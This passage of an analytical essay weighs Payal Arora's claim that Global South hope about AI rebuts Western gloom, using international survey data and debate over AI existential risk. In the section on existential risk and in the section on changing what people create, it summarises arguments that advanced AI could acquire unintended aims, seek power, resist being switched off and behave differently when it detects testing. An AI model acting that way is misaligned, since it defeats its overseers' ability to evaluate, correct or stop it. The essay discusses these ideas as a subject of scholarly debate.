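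Adults in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were less worried about AI than adults in the United States. Between 24% and 31% were mainly concerned and between 17% and 20% were mainly excited, similar to the shares in Germany. The typical attitude in these three countries was mixed, though they can't represent all of Africa.

Rich countries in Asia are stronger evidence against the idea that comfort breeds pessimism. In the Pew survey, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI, at 16%. South Korea and Israel, which is also rich, were the only two countries where the excited outnumbered the concerned. Singapore, richer than most of Europe, is among the countries where over 80% of people expect AI to change their lives profoundly within five years. Japan's results are mixed. Ipsos found less excitement there than in neighbouring countries, and only 19% expected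 AI to improve health, but just 28% told Pew they were mainly concerned.

Countries divide in a similar way over how they expect AI to affect jobs. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, more than 60% of respondents in Nigeria, India, Mexico, Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States and Canada, about two-thirds expected the reverse. The clearest contrast in all these surveys is between the English-speaking countries and much of Asia, and it does not match the division between rich and poor countries.

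### Hope and worry together

Surveys that let people report both hope and fear about AI find that many feel both. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 53% agreed that AI products made them excited and 52% that they made them nervous. Thailand has some of the highest approval of AI products in the world, yet in an Ipsos survey nearly three-quarters of Thais thought AI was likely to replace their job within five years, compared with 14% of Swedes. A Thai office worker may welcome AI because she expects it to help her find a better job, or she may like the apps but fear layoffs. The percentages don't show which is the case, though only the first comes close to Arora's "rational optimism".

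People can be enthusiastic about AI and still want protection from its effects. Stanford HAI reports that 58% of respondents in the Ipsos and Google survey put advances in science and medicine ahead of regulation to protect industries that AI may disrupt. India and South Africa were among the few countries where respondents leaned towards protection.

Optimism about the internet may not carry over to AI, which matters for Arora because most of her fieldwork on hope concerns phones and social media. In a 16-country survey by Carleton University, the think tank CIGI and Ipsos, two-thirds of people said they trusted the internet, up four points, while unease about AI was growing, according to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*. In another poll, by the British firm Public First, just over a third of 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years.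 That put AI ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

### Explanations for the differences

Pew's survey gives some support to Arora's explanation by age. In most of the countries surveyed, people over 50 were more likely than people under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap was widest in Greece, where 59% of the older group and 18% of the younger group were mainly concerned. If Greece had a younger population, the share of all Greeks who were mainly concerned would probably be lower.

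But age can't explain the whole pattern, because people of the same age differ greatly between countries. Among adults under 35, 20% of Germans were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of Brazilians and 47% of Americans. Young Americans were more worried than Mexicans over 50, 43% of whom were mainly concerned. Young Americans also seem to be getting gloomier. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb*, based on a June 2026 survey, shows their worry rising and their excitement falling. Pew found that 52% of all American adults were mainly concerned and 9% were mainly excited.

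Trust in government seems a more promising explanation for why concern about AI varies between countries. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while Americans came last with 31%. Across the 25 countries in the Pew survey, people tended to be less concerned about AI where more of them trusted their own country to regulate it (a correlation of about −0.5). Statistically, trust accounts for about a quarter of the variation in concern. Australia and Nigeria are among the exceptions. In Australia 65% trust their country to regulate AI, but 49% are mainly concerned, while in Nigeria 46% trust theirs and 24% are mainly concerned.

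Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 countries, people who were excited about AI had more trust in their own country to regulate it. It isn't clear which attitude causes the other. Good regulation may reassure people, or people who like AI may assume that somebody has it under control. Supporters of the governing party also tend to be more trusting, so this trust partly reflects party loyalty.

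Estimates of public trust in government on AI vary widely between surveys. Ipsos found that 61% of Argentines and 33% of Hungarians trusted their government on AI, whereas Pew found 33% in Argentina and 56% in Hungary. Differences in wording and sampling may account for this, but anyone who uses trust to explain national moods about AI has to choose between the surveys.

Economic prospects are another possible explanation for the difference. *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that James Manyika, a senior Google executive, attributed it to how people think AI can benefit society. Manyika has an interest in the subject, but his description of the Global South as "a little bit more optimistic" is closer to Pew's figures than to Arora's. In 2024, 72% of Chinese respondents and 54% of Indonesians told Ipsos that AI would improve their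 country's economy, against less than a quarter of Americans, Canadians and Dutch people. Fast growth could encourage such hopes, but it can't fully explain the difference, since Japan and South Korea have grown slowly in recent years and are among the less worried countries in the Pew survey. Manyika's explanation is also nearly circular, because expecting AI to bring benefits is almost the same as being optimistic about it.

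Whether the enthusiasm lasts may depend on exposure to AI. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. However, enthusiasts may simply read more about AI, and the pattern doesn't hold between countries. People in rich countries have heard far more about AI, but many of those countries have some of the highest levels of worry.

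Trends over time don't establish whether familiarity with AI makes people more pessimistic about it. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, while the share who were mainly concerned about it rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. India's jump in nervousness could be the start of a similar trend. But French and German opinion of AI products improved after ChatGPT arrived. China is still Arora's best evidence that familiarity need not lead to pessimism, but opinion there is hard to check. Pew's survey left China out, Gallup used volunteers from commercial web panels there, and Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos's 2025 figures for China may not appear in the company's published reports.

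## What her argument shows about warnings of AI catastrophe

Arora often mentions the end of the world, but nearly always in passing. In her essay on the tech-optimist Global South, she complains that people treat AI as a choice between "salvation or apocalypse". She told Siebert that many people in the media and academia were committed "solely to doomsday discourses". On the Applause podcast, she mocked people who sit in a corner, announce that the world is ending and propose moving to Mars.

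Arora usually doesn't mean extinction when she talks about doom. The summary of her re:publica talk begins with media declaring that "the end is near", but its examples are democracy, creativity and social relationships. On the Global Development Institute podcast, she used "existential crisis" partly for the worry that AI will leave people unsure what makes them human. Utrecht University's page about her book lists extinction among the fears in the headlines and describes these fears as legitimate. But in these talks and interviews, Arora doesn't discuss why some researchers expect people to lose control of AI.

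Arora's essay cites a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". She uses it only to support a remark about remorseful AI pioneers. The philosopher Huw Price answered the editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks. He argued that a disaster on the scale of an AI doomsday deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

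### The case for existential risk

The best-known recent version of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou sets out their reasoning in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*. A company can train an AI to act helpfully, but the AI may end up with aims that merely happened to produce helpful behaviour during training. Humans similarly evolved to eat what kept them alive and then invented artificial sweeteners. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so an AI far more capable than people would probably seek power and resist being switched off. Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%. They want an indefinite worldwide ban on research into the most advanced AI.

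A more moderate version requires only that such an outcome is possible. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) summarize it as the worry that AI systems could escape human control as they advance, with catastrophic results. They cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

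Konstantinou takes the danger seriously but is unconvinced that catastrophe is nearly certain. He argues that the vast range of strange aims a mind could have doesn't show which aims training is likely to produce. He adds that wanting to cross the street doesn't compel him to conquer the city. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) examines each step of the argument, from self-improving AI to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and concludes that writers such as Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the danger. El Louadi, who works at the University of Tunis, offers a sceptical case from the Global South that doesn't rely on how optimistic or pessimistic people are.

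### What users' hope can show

Arora's writing on doom mixes three claims: that the debate about AI leaves out most of the world, that gloomy talk is harmful, and that the dangers are overstated. She doesn't argue directly for the third, but she comes close when she tells Applause that it is "naive" to set AI against humanity.

Arora's work supports the claim that the debate about AI leaves out much of the world. She told D+C that 85% of the world's people live in the Global South, but that AI tools often don't support their languages or accents. Discussions of catastrophe have a similar gap. An essay published by the AI Now Institute argues that whether a threat is existential depends partly on how exposed and vulnerable a society is. A country with weak institutions might therefore suffer irreversible harm from AI that is far from superintelligent. *How could the United Nations Global Digital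 Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) gives the example of misinformation wars in Kenya, which began before today's chatbots. Including more of the world could therefore make the debate more pessimistic.

Users' hope says very little about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. Let C mean that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and H that users in the Global South are hopeful:

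P(C | H) = P(H | C) × P(C) / [P(H | C) × P(C) + P(H | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and that users have an 80% chance of being hopeful whether or not the danger is real. After we learn that users are hopeful, the estimate is (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%, the same as before.

It is reasonable to assume that hope is equally likely whether AI is safe or dangerous, because the feared systems don't exist yet. A student in rural Kenya can find out whether a chatbot explains fractions well, but not whether a far more capable successor would hide its aims. Someone might reply that well-behaved chatbots today are a good sign for later ones, so hope is more likely if AI is safe. If the chance of hope were 80% in a safe world and 60% in a dangerous one, the estimate would fall to about 3.8%. If hope is equally likely in both worlds, then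 so is despair, and a Dutch media student's despair is no evidence that the danger is real.

Arora's evidence matters much more for estimating what people lose when governments delay or restrict useful AI. She told D+C about Afghan women who use Claude or DeepSeek to learn and to have someone to talk to. Women in India ask AI what they can cook in fifteen minutes for elderly in-laws with dietary restrictions and children with different needs. People who think of AI as an office convenience will underestimate these losses. But human extinction would kill these users too, and the young people Arora writes about would lose the most years of life.

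How much people would lose also depends on what a government restricts. If a ban applied only to training more powerful models, people could keep today's chatbots and would lose only future improvements. Such a ban would hardly affect Lelapa AI, an African-language project that Arora praises for building tools that need few resources. A rule against health advice from chatbots would immediately hurt the users Arora writes about and do nothing to prevent humans from losing control of AI.

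A ban on advanced AI might not stay narrow, though. Konstantinou points out that AI is becoming more efficient, so a dangerous system might one day run in a small, hard-to-find data centre. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that some technologies might require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Women in Kabul and gay people in Kampala would have good reason to fear governments with that power.

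### Do warnings distract or paralyze people?

Arora's direct evidence that gloom causes paralysis is anecdotal. On the Global Development Institute podcast, she said that some of her students, especially in gender studies, were in therapy because they felt they were drowning in pessimism. She described their guilt over the water that ChatGPT uses, which is a different worry from extinction. In her essay, Arora also describes an Argentine filmmaker who felt guilty about using AI until one day he stopped apologizing and "felt light", but his guilt had not stopped him from using it.

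Hoes and Gilardi tested the related claim that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

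The extinction stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones. The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

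This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or deepfakes. It doesn't rule out an effect from years of such headlines and, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A foundation could move its grants from deepfake abuse to superintelligence even if the public worried equally about both.

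*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another version of the distraction argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment that draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

Arora's claim is about action, which is harder to test. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI and whether people signed it, but their article includes no results for either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing her claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They surveyed 1,063 American adults about 18 messages on six themes to find which ones would best prompt people to act, for instance by adding their name to a petition or getting in touch with a representative. Each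 person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, while those about jobs and children ranked highest.

This partly supports Arora, since talk of extinction seems to be a poor way to get people to act. But the most successful messages were also about harm, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that framing jobs and children in terms of risk made those messages stronger. That counts against her claim that negativity does not inspire change. People seem to respond better to dangers they can imagine in their own families. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether an extinction warning makes people less active than no message at all. None of the six themes was hopeful, and the survey measured what people intended to do, not what they did afterwards.

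A study of a book talk at Harvard, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), found that warnings can persuade people who choose to hear them, though it had no comparison group. The audience's median estimate of existential risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates tended to rise most among people who knew least about the subject. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. This suggests that they weren't resigned to it, though agreeing with a statement takes little effort.

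None of these three studies recruited participants in the Global South, so they don't show whether a warning about extinction would discourage a young Nigerian, make her angry or leave her unmoved.

It is also unclear how much extinction talk people hear. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy observed in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties. Trippenbach and colleagues found that web searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after prominent warnings. If the gloom in Arora's classrooms is widespread, extinction warnings are probably not its main source.

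### Can people change what they have created?

Arora's most direct answer to fears about control is that "if we can create it, we can also change it". She told Applause that technology, like evolution, is always unfinished, and that AI can help limit its own harms, for instance by detecting synthetic images. This is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks a reporting form or a biased dataset cannot be changed.

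Her argument is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument is about developers who try to shape a system and get one they didn't intend. Developers train advanced models instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so they need tests to discover what they have made. But these models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Konstantinou notes that existing systems seem to behave differently in test-like conditions.

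A model that suspects it is being tested can still behave well for the right reasons, but its good results are less informative, just as a restaurant's clean kitchen is less reassuring if the chef knew the inspector was coming. Developers can still change such a model, but they may not realize they need to.

Arora's "we" is also doubtful. If a few companies hold too much power over AI, as she complains elsewhere, most of the people she writes about can't change the most advanced models. Konstantinou has a related fear, that developers will succeed in controlling powerful AI and make it serve a handful of executives, investors and military leaders.

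### Other critics of doom

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna share Arora's impatience with talk of extinction but agree with her on little else. They argue that people who promise utopia and people who predict doom both exaggerate what the machines can do. In 2023 they argued that such talk diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. Arora thinks Western critics underrate what AI does for people with few alternatives, while Bender and Hanna think the public overrates it. They encourage readers to resist AI products, the kind of advice Arora blames for her students' despair.

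Arora has more in common with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades, because people and organizations adapt slowly. They want to make society and its institutions better able to withstand harm. Arora similarly told D+C that the rise of AI should be "a call to reform our institutions". Unlike Arora, Narayanan and Kapoor consider how AI might develop and give reasons to doubt that it will escape human control. Those reasons help in judging the size of the danger, which users' hope does not.

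Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, hold a similar middle position. They take long-term risks seriously but object that superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already need governing.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, is an industry optimist. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter written a week after the 2023 statement on extinction, he said he respected scientists who had signed the statement but didn't see how AI could cause extinction. Like Arora, he wanted to talk about more realistic risks. But Ng disputes the prediction itself, so evidence about how AI systems behave could prove him right or wrong, whereas Arora mostly objects to the mood that such predictions create.

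In *The AI Apocalypse*, the essayist Ruby Thelot (2026) criticizes the people who predict AI doom. Thelot compares their story with Jewish and Christian prophecies in which tribulation comes before paradise, and notes that its leading visionaries are overwhelmingly Western men. The resemblance is a good reason to ask why the story appeals to people, but Thelot's conclusion that the warnings should matter less to policymakers doesn't follow. Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction on how AI training works, and it could be right even if it resembles religious prophecy.

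### Alarm outside the West

The Chinese public is enthusiastic about AI, but in November 2023 its government signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from an international summit in Britain warning that the most advanced AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, deliberately or not. India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria signed it too. The declaration doesn't mention extinction, and a government's signature isn't evidence of what its citizens think. But China's signature shows that official concern about catastrophe can exist alongside widespread public hope.

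Indian writers have also discussed whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The film *Oppenheimer* reminded V. Anantha Nageswaran, India's chief economic adviser, and his co-author Tripathi of the risk, and they returned to the subject in August 2023. In *Artificial vs human intelligence*, they wrote that whether AI destroys civilization depends on how far people let it "enslave us" (Nageswaran and Tripathi, 2023). Paras Chopra, who founded the Indian AI lab Lossfunk, read Yudkowsky and Soares's book to find out whether his own work might do harm. He wrote in *Human behavior is an intuition-pump for AI risk* that his estimate of the chance of doom was now "definitely non-zero", though the book didn't convince him that a ban was the answer.

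In The Navhind Times' *AI*, the Indian author Disha K Daniel explains national moods differently from Arora. She argues that "tone often reflects position". In her view, Americans worry about long-term risk because they are building the most powerful systems, while India is optimistic because it is mainly putting AI to use. China doesn't fit this well, since its labs build advanced models and its public is still hopeful. But Daniel also notes that India's plans to build its own models would raise the same questions of control. She writes that "listening to American AI warnings does not mean adopting American anxiety", and asks whether India can "afford to remain purely optimistic", which is almost the reverse of Arora's line about who can afford to despair.

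An AI safety organizer in Nigeria wrote *Longtermism and Global AI Governance*, an essay about the view that protecting future generations should be a moral priority. The organizer proposes that bodies such as the African Union set up advisory councils on long-term technological risks, and answers the objection that safety work should concentrate on places with leading AI labs. "If a misaligned AI emerges tomorrow, yes, the labs matter most," the organizer writes. But if AI changes society gradually, the question of who benefits and who governs "becomes just as existential".

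A reader replied that longtermism could become a "paralyzing concept" that leaves people struggling while others speculate. Arora makes a similar complaint. The organizer agreed that longtermism could sound detached, but argued that better education and stronger institutions would help people now and prepare countries for later dangers. The organizer described attending to both immediate needs and later dangers as a matter of survival for people in the Global South.
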